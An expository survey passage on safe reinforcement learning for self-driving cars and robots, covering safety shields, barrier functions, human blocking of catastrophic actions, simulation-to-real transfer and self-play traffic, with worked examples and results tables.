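With the full image, the average training episode lasted only 8.5 metres, so the safety driver had to intervene repeatedly. But the car made at most a few dozen mistakes, all at walking or jogging speed. The drone had far more collisions, 11,500, though the tasks are hardly comparable. The car had to follow one lane and did not need to deal with traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver could end the episode and delete it from the training data.

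Kendall and colleagues had also already done some of the trial and error in a simulator, where they chose the learning rate, the exploration settings and the rule for ending an episode. They expected learning from interventions to become harder as the car improved, because the driver would intervene less often. A safety driver reduces the damage from each mistake, but the car still needs to make mistakes to learn.

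### Robots that need somebody to pick them up

A robot may need help even when nothing breaks. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and then cannot reach it. Training stops until a person puts the object back, so somebody has to keep watching. The paper's algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and signals for help if the robot enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer human interventions than existing methods.

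This problem is more obvious in humanoid robots, because they fall over. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robotic system acts as a teacher while a humanoid learns in the real world. The teacher protects and guides the humanoid, detects failures, and repositions it to try again. This automates much of the safety driver's job, but people still have to design and tune the sequence of exercises for each task. The teacher also cannot support larger humanoids, whose falls would presumably do more damage.

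Real hardware can also make the reward harder to measure. The humanoid trained on a treadmill had no sensors for the force between its feet and the ground, which any simulator provides. A designer who trains on a real robot to get more realistic physics may therefore have to drop some terms from the reward.

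## Blocking dangerous actions during training

The safety driver in Kendall and colleagues' experiment took over after the car had left its lane. A program can step in earlier, before the car carries out an action at all. Engineers call such a program a shield or a safety filter, and it works as a loop around the agent:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A checker predicts what the action would lead to.
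3. The car carries out the action if the prediction is acceptable. Otherwise the shield substitutes a safe one.
4. The agent receives a reward and a new observation, and learns from them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is an early paper on using a shield to block an agent's dangerous actions. An agent learns from a crash penalty only after it crashes, but a shield can in principle prevent even the first crash. Someone has to supply knowledge about danger beforehand, though, because the agent can't be sure of acquiring it safely from its own experience. Variants of shielding differ mainly in what that knowledge is.

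### A car that may not hold its speed

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can brake at up to 5 m/s², and has a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. Its shortest stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its maximum deceleration, or 400/10 = 40 metres, so it can still stop before the obstacle.

The agent proposes to hold its speed for the next half-second. The car would cover 10 metres in that time and be 35 metres from the obstacle, but it needs 40 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the action. A shield that checked only for collisions within the half-second would have allowed the action, and the car would then have hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even with full braking afterwards.

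Full braking would be a safe replacement, but many shields change the agent's action only as much as safety requires. Here that means braking at about 2.4 m/s². After half a second the car is moving at 18.8 m/s, and its gap and stopping distance are both about 35.3 metres.

These figures are correct only if the shield's model of the brakes is accurate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 metres. In that case, the car was already too close before the agent proposed an action, and no safe action is available to the shield.

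### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, written h, measures how much room for safety is left. For the car, h is the gap minus the stopping distance, which is 45 − 40 = 5 metres. As long as h is at least 0, the car can stop in time. The shield accepts an action if

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where h(now) is the margin in the current state, h(next) is the margin after the action, and α (alpha) is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. With α at 0.2, a margin of 5 metres may shrink to 4, then to 3.2, then to 2.56. It can approach zero but never pass it.

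| α | Smallest margin allowed after the step | Gentlest braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2.5 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 1 | 0 m | 2.4 m/s² |

A low α makes the shield intervene earlier, but it makes no difference far from any obstacle. With a gap of 200 metres, the margin is 160 metres. An α of 0.2 allows that margin to shrink by 32 metres, and holding speed shrinks it by only 10, so the shield does not intervene.

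With several obstacles, the filter looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal that meets the condition for all of them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) applies this to teams of robots that share a space. Each pair of robots adds a constraint, so a team of 3 has 3 such constraints and a team of 20 has 190. For 20 robots, the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between two control steps. When no action meets every condition, for instance because a robot is already coasting towards an obstacle, the paper's filter allows the smallest violation it can.

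Constructing a barrier function also takes expertise. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the designer needs an accurate model of how the machine moves, and that finding a valid function is often hard even with one. The paper makes the same criticism of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes in advance the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. The classical form of this method is practical only when a few numbers are enough to describe the state.

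### A cautious policy to fall back on

A designer without an exact model may still have a policy that drives slowly but safely, perhaps from training in an imperfect simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build a method called SOOPER around such a policy. A new policy does the driving, and the cautious one takes over when the next action might exceed the episode's safety budget. At step t, the new policy may carry out action a in state s only if

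cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

where d is the budget and γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the further cost if the car takes this action and then leaves the driving to the cautious policy. Say the budget is 10 and the car has used 4. If the discounted estimate for a fast line past an obstacle is 5, the total is 9 and the car may try it. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

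The estimate is high because SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty. It trains several neural networks to predict how the car will move, and applies the penalty wherever their predictions disagree. An unfamiliar manoeuvre therefore gets a higher estimate until the car has gathered data about similar ones.

The new policy practises riskier driving in simulations run by these networks. A simulated drive ends as soon as the rule would call in the cautious policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. The agent can therefore earn more by finding safe behaviour that beats the cautious policy. It also gets a bonus for going where the networks' predictions disagree, which steers the real car towards useful data.

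Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the car keeps to its budget in every training episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A car facing the unknown side road could have no such guarantee. SOOPER has one because the proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that similar situations have similar outcomes, and that the truth lies within the model's estimated range of uncertainty. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but the networks could all be wrong in the same way. The budget also limits only the expected cost, so an occasional episode can still exceed it.

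In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a cautious policy trained on incorrect physics and then continued learning with the correct physics. It stayed within its limit throughout training in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. SOOPER was then used to train a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its cautious policy and kept to the constraint throughout.

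Unlike Gandhi and colleagues' drone, the race car didn't have to learn by crashing, because it started with a cautious policy that already contained much of what the drone had to discover.

### A safe region that grows

A designer may know of only a small set of safe situations. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* how far an agent can expand such a set without leaving it. For each pair of a state and an action, their agent keeps a list of every next state it still considers possible. A pair belongs to the safe zone only if each state on its list is allowed and has at least one action that is also in the zone.

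The agent first tries everything inside the zone, which reduces each list there to the one true outcome. It then uses these outcomes to shorten the lists outside the zone and recalculates which combinations are safe. It repeats both steps until the zone stops growing.

To learn about what lies outside the zone from data inside it, the agent needs a similarity assumption like Liaw and Plaut's, but here L limits how quickly outcomes, rather than rewards, can change with distance. If L is 2 and the agent has seen the outcome of one combination, it knows that a combination 1 unit away will have an outcome within 2 units of the one it saw. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can't keep growing unless data from inside it can reduce the uncertainty outside, which is why almost all methods of this kind assume some continuity.

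The test used a simulated object that moves along a line, with 41 possible positions, 31 speeds and 5 accelerations. The agent knew the true outcomes in a small region around standing still and had only rough knowledge of them elsewhere. The correct value of L was 1.73.

| What the agent knew exactly at the start | L assumed | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the largest possible safe zone |
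|---|---|---|---|
| Small region around standing still | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Small region around standing still | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Small region around standing still | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Standing still only | 1.73 | 1 | 0.04% |

The method explored without violating a constraint, but setting L only 16 per cent too high confined the agent to about a hundredth of the safe zone. Setting L too low is worse, because the agent may rule out the true outcome and treat a dangerous action as safe. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent can explore further, without going below the true value. In most real tasks nobody knows the true value, although data from the machine can help to estimate it. In another test, with a pendulum, the explored area stopped growing after 14 rounds, before it covered the whole safe zone.

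Their method also assumes that an action always has the same outcome in the same state, which fails for a rover that may slip on sand. Shinde and colleagues allow for random movement, provided that the robot knows the probabilities. A new place joins their robot's safe set only if it meets three conditions:

- The place itself is safe.
- The robot can get there without risking an unsafe state on the way.
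- It can get back to its starting region, again without risk.

The last condition would stop a rover from driving into a crater with safe ground at the bottom but walls too steep to climb.

### Learning what to block

A shield can also learn from data which states are dangerous. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to make cautious estimates of how safe each state is. They proved an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every round of training.

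Such a bound still permits some failures, and a learned estimate needs examples of danger. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned shield, stores unsafe and nearly unsafe moments from earlier in training so that the shield doesn't forget them as the policy changes. This guards against the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described, but the agent has to get into those situations first. A learned shield is therefore easier to justify in a simulator, or on a machine that can withstand minor collisions, than on a road.

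### A person with a veto

When nobody can write down what counts as dangerous in a task, a person can check the agent's actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. A person watched every frame and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe. The agent then received a penalty, and the game carried out a safe action instead.

After four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker replaced the person. It had been trained to imitate the person's decisions, and it screened the agent's actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low enough to block some harmless actions, because failing to block a catastrophic one would be worse.

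Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they had to declare some:

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths fell from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000 |

Without oversight, the agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when it supervised agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Road Runner Blocker was much weaker because catastrophes in that game are more varied, and the agent found situations that the network misclassified.

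Pong and Space Invaders were also favourable cases because a player can avoid the catastrophe by changing course at the last moment, so the person watching needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Driving has both kinds of danger. A supervisor can easily stop a car from pulling out in front of a lorry, but may not notice in time that it is approaching an icy bend too fast.

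Human labour is the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of a person's time. If an agent needs 100 million steps and takes ten a second, a person working eight hours a day would need almost a year to watch them all. The Blocker reduces this time only if catastrophes are frequent and simple enough for it to learn from a few hours of examples.

On real robots, people still do much of the work of blocking dangerous actions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), operators generally have to monitor the robot, decide when to take over and correct it themselves. The paper's method gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backup.

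### What blocking costs

A shield may slow an agent's learning by restricting what it can try. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this slowdown to an avoidable flaw in ATACOM, a safety layer for robots. Near a boundary, ATACOM scales down movement both toward and away from it. This makes it hard for a drone beside a wall to hit the wall, but also hard for it to fly away, so it spends much of its early training stuck there.

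Their new rule calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to the boundary, and leaves the action unchanged if it wouldn't. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that plays air hockey, a simplified version of that arm, and a drone that follows a target around a pillar, with 15 training runs for each method. Agents with the new rule learned faster than those with the original ATACOM in all three tasks, and usually performed better in the end.

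Violations stayed close to zero with both versions, though the new one allowed slightly more at the very start. The air hockey arm also moved faster, which could cause small violations because the safety layer's model left out part of the arm's control system. When the agent had to learn the constraints from data, the rule made no clear difference on one of the two tasks tried.

On two of the tasks, an agent with no safety layer performed better by breaking the constraints, which is the trade-off one would expect between safety and performance. But on the full robot arm, the agent with no safety layer couldn't learn to play at all. The constraints made that task easier by keeping the arm in the part of its range where useful play happens. Saunders and colleagues also saw no harm from blocking, and their blocked agents improved faster than agents that only received penalties.

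In theory, filtering doesn't have to worsen an agent's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy that trains and drives with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained to satisfy the constraints. The result concerns only final performance, and an agent could take a long time to reach it.

### Adding the barrier afterwards

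A designer could avoid any slowdown by training without a shield and adding one at the end. But the policy would then have no experience of having its actions changed. For example, it may keep steering toward a gap that the shield prevents it from entering, and get stuck.

*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the barrier inside the training loop of a four-legged robot. The robot measures distances in 41 directions, and the barrier combines them into one margin. The policy chooses α at each step, and it learned to raise α in open areas and lower it in narrow ones. Training also penalises the difference between the command the policy proposes and the one the barrier lets through, which encourages the policy to propose safe commands itself.

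They compared several methods in simulated rooms, each 10 metres square and full of obstacles. These are the results of 300 trials per method in the hardest rooms:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 90% | 5% |
| SEA-Nav without the barrier | 74% | 12% |
| SEA-Nav without the penalty for extreme or abrupt commands | 57% | 18% |
| OCR, a filter that corrects any finished policy | 56% | 18% |

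The gap between SEA-Nav and OCR fits the idea that a late filter conflicts with the policy, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Removing the barrier from SEA-Nav is a cleaner comparison, and it more than doubled the collisions. Removing the penalty for extreme or abrupt commands hurt performance more, so the barrier was not the most important part of the system.

Results on a real robot were mixed, with ten trials in each of four places. On an obstacle course, OCR collided in every trial and SEA-Nav collided once. When a pedestrian crossed the robot's path, OCR collided once and SEA-Nav twice.

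Chen and colleagues softened the mathematics of a safety barrier so that the policy could learn through it. Their robot collided in 5 per cent of trials, so the barrier isn't a shield in the strict sense. If one wall is 50 centimetres to the left and another is 51 centimetres to the right, a strict barrier reacts only to the nearer one, and a tiny movement can reverse the direction of its correction. The softened barrier smoothly blends its responses to the two walls, which stops the robot from jittering, but they state that it gives no certified guarantee of safety.

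### Taking the shield away

An agent trained behind a shield may have learned nothing about avoiding crashes, even if it never crashed during training. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with a barrier filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action. When they switched off the filter, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

The braking car shows one reason. At 20 m/s with 45 metres left, and with α at 1, the agent may propose to accelerate, hold its speed or brake gently. The shield replaces each of these with braking at 2.4 m/s², so all three lead to the same reward and next state. If the algorithm credits the result to the proposed action, it gets no evidence that accelerating is dangerous. Researchers call this action aliasing. The shield also keeps the car out of near-collisions, so the agent never practises getting out of one.

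Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training so that the policy learns from the actions the robots actually carried out and also imitates the filter's outputs in artificial situations where robots are about to collide. A computer can calculate these outputs, so no robot has to come close to crashing.

Tested without the filter, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. By the rule of three, this rules out a collision rate above about 1 in 600 with 95 per cent confidence, if the episodes are representative. Robots whose policies received the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes. An earlier method, CBF-RL, trains with the filter and adds a barrier term to the reward. With local sensing, robots trained this way collided in at most 2.7 per cent of episodes with one robot, but in up to 44 per cent with three.

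An imitation of a filter is never perfect, but its errors need not build up. Suppose that at each step the policy misses the barrier condition by at most e metres. The effect of each miss shrinks by the factor 1 − α with every later step, so the total is at most

e + (1 − α)e + (1 − α)²e + … = e/α

If α is 0.2 and misses are at most 10 centimetres, a robot that starts safely goes no more than 50 centimetres past its safety margin, however long it drives. If the margin is wider than 50 centimetres, the robot doesn't touch anything. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a version of this for robots that can change their velocity instantly, which a car can't do.

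Penalizing every blocked action also discourages the agent from proposing dangerous ones, but this may not be enough once the blocking stops. Saunders and colleagues had a person block a Pong agent's dangerous actions at first, then let the agent act freely with a heavy penalty for each catastrophe. The agent mostly avoided the forbidden zone but still entered it at a low rate, because it periodically forgot the danger. They concluded that the Blocker should stay in place permanently.

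Many designers keep the shield after training, which makes dependence on it less of a problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and afterwards, and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that it seldom has to correct. But the shield must then keep working for as long as the machine is in use. It can fail if a sensor breaks or the road is more slippery than its model assumes, and a policy that has relied on it may not have learned to avoid danger without it.

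A policy that is rarely overridden may still be unsafe without the shield, which could be keeping it away from the places where it would propose something dangerous. Designers can test this by switching off the shield in a simulator and counting the collisions, which is how Gadipudi and colleagues arrived at their 98 per cent.

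## Training in simulation and moving to the real world

Gadipudi and colleagues could switch off their robots' safety filter because the robots were simulated and nothing broke. A policy that learns from free crashes is useful on a road only if it still avoids collisions there. Four kinds of difference can get in the way:

- **Physics.** The real car brakes, steers or grips differently from the simulated one.
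- **Perception.** A simulator can give the policy the exact position and speed of every nearby car. A real car has to work these out from cameras and other sensors.
- **Other road users.** People don't drive like the simulated traffic.
- **Simulator errors.** The program registers a crash that didn't happen, or misses one that did.

Each needs its own remedy. Varying the grip of the tyres, for example, does nothing to prepare a policy for an impatient driver.

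### Brakes that differ from car to car

Suppose a simulated car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and always brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the agent loses a little reward for every second on the road, it learns to brake as late as it safely can, about 34 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road, where the real car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same policy hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Training did not discourage braking this late, because it never led to a crash in simulation.

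The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means drawing the simulator's physical settings at random for each episode. Say the braking strength can be anything from 4 to 8 m/s², with every value equally likely, and the policy cannot tell which it has:

| Car starts braking at | Weakest brakes that still stop it | Episodes that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 5.9 m/s² | 47% |
| 40 m | 5.0 m/s² | 25% |
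| 45 m | 4.4 m/s² | 11% |
| 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0% |

Braking at 34 metres now causes a crash in nearly half of all episodes, so training penalises it. With a large enough penalty, the policy learns to brake at about 50 metres. The real car's brakes then only have to fall within the simulated range, rather than match those of any one simulated car. Similarly, a car that turns less sharply than expected runs wide in a bend, and a policy trained on many such cars learns to correct its path as it drives.

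This robustness makes the policy slower, because a car with the strongest brakes could have waited until 25 metres to brake. The policy can also fail outside the range of braking strengths used in training. On ice, with braking at 2 m/s², the car would need 100 metres to stop, and the cautious policy would still crash.

A policy can be less cautious if its inputs describe how the car responds to its controls. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomise how strongly each Gigaflow car responds to throttle and steering, and give the policy these values as inputs. One network can then learn to brake early in a sluggish car and later in a responsive one, but somebody has to measure the values for a real car. The Tartu cars could drive in CARLA only after training with variation in steering and acceleration that was not included in the policy's inputs.

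Randomisation changes the numbers in a physical model but doesn't add effects that the model leaves out. A kinematic model calculates a car's path from its speed and steering angle and ignores forces, so no choice of numbers makes the car skid. Wu and colleagues found that randomising kinematic settings made their TerraZero policies more robust, but they regard tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics as an open problem that randomisation alone does not fully solve.

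*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains an agent to drive a virtual car and keeps a real car closely aligned with the virtual one. The real car drove stably without further training, and its deviation from the virtual car stayed small. The paper argues that this should make the method robust to changes in tyres, road friction and weather, because the policy no longer has to deal with them. But the real car still has to be physically able to follow the virtual one, and the paper leaves higher speeds and off-road driving to future work.

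### When the simulator causes the crash

A simulator bug matters more as the cars improve. Suppose the cars crash once every 3 million kilometres, and a bug registers a false crash once every million. Over 3 million kilometres, the simulator records one real crash and three false ones. Early in training, when the cars crash every few kilometres, nobody would notice the same bug.

Once collisions and departures from the road were extremely rare in Gigaflow, bugs that were also extremely rare caused most of those that remained. One bug came from rounding errors in the map files, which left thin gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide. The simulator builds its roads from four-sided tiles about a metre long, and normally counts a car as off the road if its centre or any of its corners lies outside every tile. A car whose corner landed in a gap was therefore penalised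 for leaving the road while driving in the middle of it. The developers fixed this by counting any point within 15 centimetres of a tile as on the road.

To find such errors, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained policies until incidents were rare, watched recordings of the incidents, and separated the policy's bad decisions from coding and rounding errors. They then fixed those errors and trained again, repeating the process many times. Each round improved both the training and the benchmark results.

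To fix a rare bug, the researchers had to reproduce the exact steps that led to it. They built recording and visualisation tools for this, and credit these tools with much of the project's success. They also made simplified versions of the simulator. The smallest, with a single car, could train a policy fully in under 20 minutes, so they repeatedly retrained from scratch to catch new bugs soon after somebody introduced them.

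If the simulator misses a collision, the agent receives no penalty and the developers have no recording of the crash to watch. Gigaflow reduces this risk by tracing the path of each car's corners from one step to the next, so two fast cars cannot pass through each other undetected between steps. Developers can also test the policy in other simulators, which have their own collision code. Gigaflow's policy passed this check on three benchmarks.

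### Traffic made of strangers

In self-play, every other driver is a copy of the policy. The copies may learn that the car on the left goes first when two of them meet at a narrow gap. This rule works between copies, but it can fail when one of them meets a driver who has learned a different rule.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the University of Freiburg, Bosch and other institutions, measures how much this matters. Its test suite, BehaviorBench, starts each scene from a recording of real traffic. One set contains 1,000 scenes chosen at random, and another contains 1,000 with a lot of interaction, such as crossing paths, merges and blocked lanes. The policy under test drives one car. The rest of the traffic can be any of the following:

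- copies of a policy trained by self-play;
- cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula for keeping a safe gap;
- SMART, a model that imitates human drivers;
- recorded human drivers, who repeat their original paths and do not react;
- cautious, normal or aggressive drivers, or a mixture of the three, all produced by one network with different reward weights.

The researchers trained policies by self-play for 10¹¹ steps, or about 317 years of driving, and tested them at intervals on the interactive scenes. They counted only collisions that were the tested car's fault. With a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the cars hardly ever hit copies of themselves at any stage of training. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, their collision rate was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily with training. A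 more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap in collision rate between the two kinds of traffic.

So the extra practice mostly taught the cars to drive with each other. Even Intelligent Driver Model cars are not difficult to drive among, since they stay in their lanes and react predictably to the car in front. The self-play policy caused the most collisions when driving among recorded human drivers. That test is harsher than real traffic in one respect, because recorded drivers can't react, while a real driver would often brake or swerve to avoid a car that makes a mistake.

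A low crash rate among copies of the same policy, such as Gigaflow's, therefore measures how well the cars cooperate with each other. The rate could stay just as low even if the cars became worse at driving among people.

### Caution that causes collisions

A more cautious driving policy does not necessarily prevent collisions in unfamiliar traffic. When the researchers put their cautious, normal and aggressive policies among Intelligent Driver Model cars, the cautious policy collided slightly more often than the normal one and reached its goal least often. The aggressive policy reached its goal most often, but it also collided most often and gave the least comfortable ride.

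The researchers attribute these extra collisions to hesitation, which can be dangerous in dense traffic. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible, because a car that starts to pull out and then stops halfway is in more danger than one that waits or keeps going.

A hybrid planner combines the self-play policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that won a planning competition in 2023. At each step, PDM generates 15 possible paths at different speeds, predicts the next four seconds assuming all other cars keep their current velocity, and takes the path with the best score. PDM is reliable in ordinary traffic but cannot change lanes, so a stopped lorry can block it indefinitely. In the hybrid, the self-play policy takes over when all 15 paths score zero. The planner still simulates each of the policy's most probable actions for one second before picking the best.

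The table gives average scores out of 100. A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

| Scenes and traffic | PDM | Self-play policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, self-play copies | 29 | 60 | 59 |
| Interactive, Intelligent Driver Model | 24 | 47 | 48 |
| Interactive, recorded humans | 21 | 39 | 42 |
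| Random, self-play copies | 67 | 64 | 71 |
| Random, Intelligent Driver Model | 64 | 59 | 66 |
| Random, recorded humans | 57 | 53 | 61 |

The hybrid is best in every row except the first, where the self-play policy drives among copies of itself. The hybrid's gains are clearer in random scenes than in interactive ones, where it beats the self-play policy by a few points at most. On nuPlan, which also uses the Intelligent Driver Model, the self-play policy scored 91.5 for avoiding collisions, PDM 97.9 and the hybrid 98.4, so nearly all of the hybrid's safety there comes from the rules. BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

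### The case for more varied copies

In Gigaflow, copies of the same policy drive differently because the cars have random reward weights. A car has no access to the weights of the cars around it, so at a junction it can't tell in advance whether another driver always yields or runs red lights. It has to learn to drive in a way that works with both.

This appears to have helped, since Gigaflow's policy did well on three benchmarks with different kinds of unfamiliar traffic. CARLA's cars follow rules and change lanes, nuPlan's follow the lane centre, and Waymax's follow recorded human paths while adjusting their speed by formula. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls reward conditioning a compelling solution but notes that it needed an enormous amount of training and that designers must now choose the range from which to draw the weights instead of the weights themselves.

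The evidence that conditioning helps is weaker than the evidence that Gigaflow as a whole works. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps as the BehaviorBench policies, and its traffic included deliberately bad drivers. Either could explain part of the difference. The cleanest test would be to train one system twice, with and without random reward weights, and run both versions among drivers they did not train with.

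*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Its method, PHASE, trained a small conditioned policy on 22 sections of American highway for 3 billion steps. The researchers then tested it on 512 ten-second scenes of recorded highway traffic, each with at least one lane change. PHASE did much better than an earlier self-play method on every measure, although both had trained on the same artificial scenes. The paper attributes the improvement to the conditioning, its way of generating scenes and its way of stabilising training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity either.

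### Half an hour of human driving

Training on human driving data can also prepare a policy to drive among people. Cornelisse and colleagues added a small amount of this data to self-play with their minimal reward.

They first trained an anchor, a network that imitates human drivers. Half an hour of recordings, or 200 scenes of nine seconds, was enough for a rough imitation. They then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play and added a penalty for differing from the anchor:

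penalty = 0.075 × Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the anchor waits for a gap 90 per cent of the time and cuts in 10 per cent of the time. The penalty is 0.028 if the policy does each half the time, and 0.132 if it cuts in 90 per cent of the time. It is 0 if the policy and the anchor agree. The penalty is small enough for the policy to depart from the anchor where doing so earns reward, and the finished policies drove much better than the anchors they had learned from.

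Training ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A training scene, which the paper also calls a map, is a piece of road with starting positions and destinations for the cars. The table shows at-fault collision rates in the 200 most interactive of 10,000 test scenes, each run ten times.

| Training scenes | Human driving | Among Intelligent Driver Model cars | Among recorded humans |
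|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 | none | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | none | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | none | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 30 minutes | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 3 hours | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Varying the roads made by far the largest difference. Cars trained on only ten scenes had presumably learned those ten places rather than how to drive. The benefit of adding scenes had levelled off by 10,000.

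The effect of human data depends on the traffic. In traffic with recorded human drivers, half an hour of human data roughly halved the collision rate. In traffic with Intelligent Driver Model cars, the improvement is too small to be sure of, because each of the lower rates has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. In the larger set of 10,000 random scenes with recorded human drivers, the rate fell from 2.1 per cent without human data to 0.7 per cent with half an hour and 0.6 per cent with three hours. Thirty hours did not reduce it further.

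Cornelisse and colleagues attribute part of the effect to discounting, which makes a plain self-play agent hurry. The plain agent finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average. The agent with the anchor took 6.4 seconds, kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way more at junctions. Its worst collision involved a change in speed of 7.4 m/s, compared with 14.8 m/s for the plain agent. The paper reports that 23 per cent of the plain agent's collisions involved a change of more than 15 miles per hour (6.7 m/s), against 2 per cent with the anchor. The paper's average for the plain agent, 2.1 m/s, is too low to fit its own breakdown of the collisions, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

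They also trained agents among the recorded humans instead of copies of themselves. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with recorded humans, a lower rate than any of the anchored agents, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes with copies of themselves. As in BehaviorBench, the agents did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in. Because recorded drivers never react, Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that even the best result among them doesn't show how the car would do on a road.

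*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor, a model trained on the full Waymo collection of human driving. The agent earns more reward for actions that the model rates as more likely for a human driver. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, its agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. The small anchor has the advantage of needing only half an hour of driving, which a developer in a new city could record in an afternoon.

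### From boxes to camera images

All of these policies receive lists of objects instead of images. The lists in nuPlan and Waymax come from real sensors, so they contain some real errors, including hidden cars, wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. Gigaflow's policy handled these errors even though its training had included only simple noise. But other software had already turned the sensor data into objects, which a car on the road has to do itself.

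Training from realistic images would be slow, because a computer has to draw every one of billions of views. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, avoid this by drawing a very simple world. Cars and pedestrians are boxes, lane markings are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Their simulator, Gigapixel, produces about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. They train in three stages:

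1. A teacher policy learns by self-play from lists of objects, in the manner of Gigaflow, for 25 billion steps.
2. A student policy drives all the cars using only the box images. In each situation it gets into, the teacher provides the path it would have taken, and the student learns to match it. This takes 150 million steps.
3. The researchers pair real camera photographs with box images of the same scenes. They retrain the part of the student that processes images until a photograph produces nearly the same internal signals as its box image. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

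In the second stage, the student learns from a teacher because trial and error with images takes far too long. In a comparison with a smaller network, learning from the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach the same level. Because the student does the driving, it also makes its own mistakes and learns how the teacher would recover from them.

Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real places in photographic detail. It scored 38.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.7 for an imitator, the same network trained to copy human drivers. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the student scored only 21.6, compared with the imitator's 32.5. The imitator tended to drive fast and so outran the attacking cars, while the student gave way to them and often got stuck. The student's average speed in collisions was 1.95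 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator, which corresponds to about a seventh of the kinetic energy.

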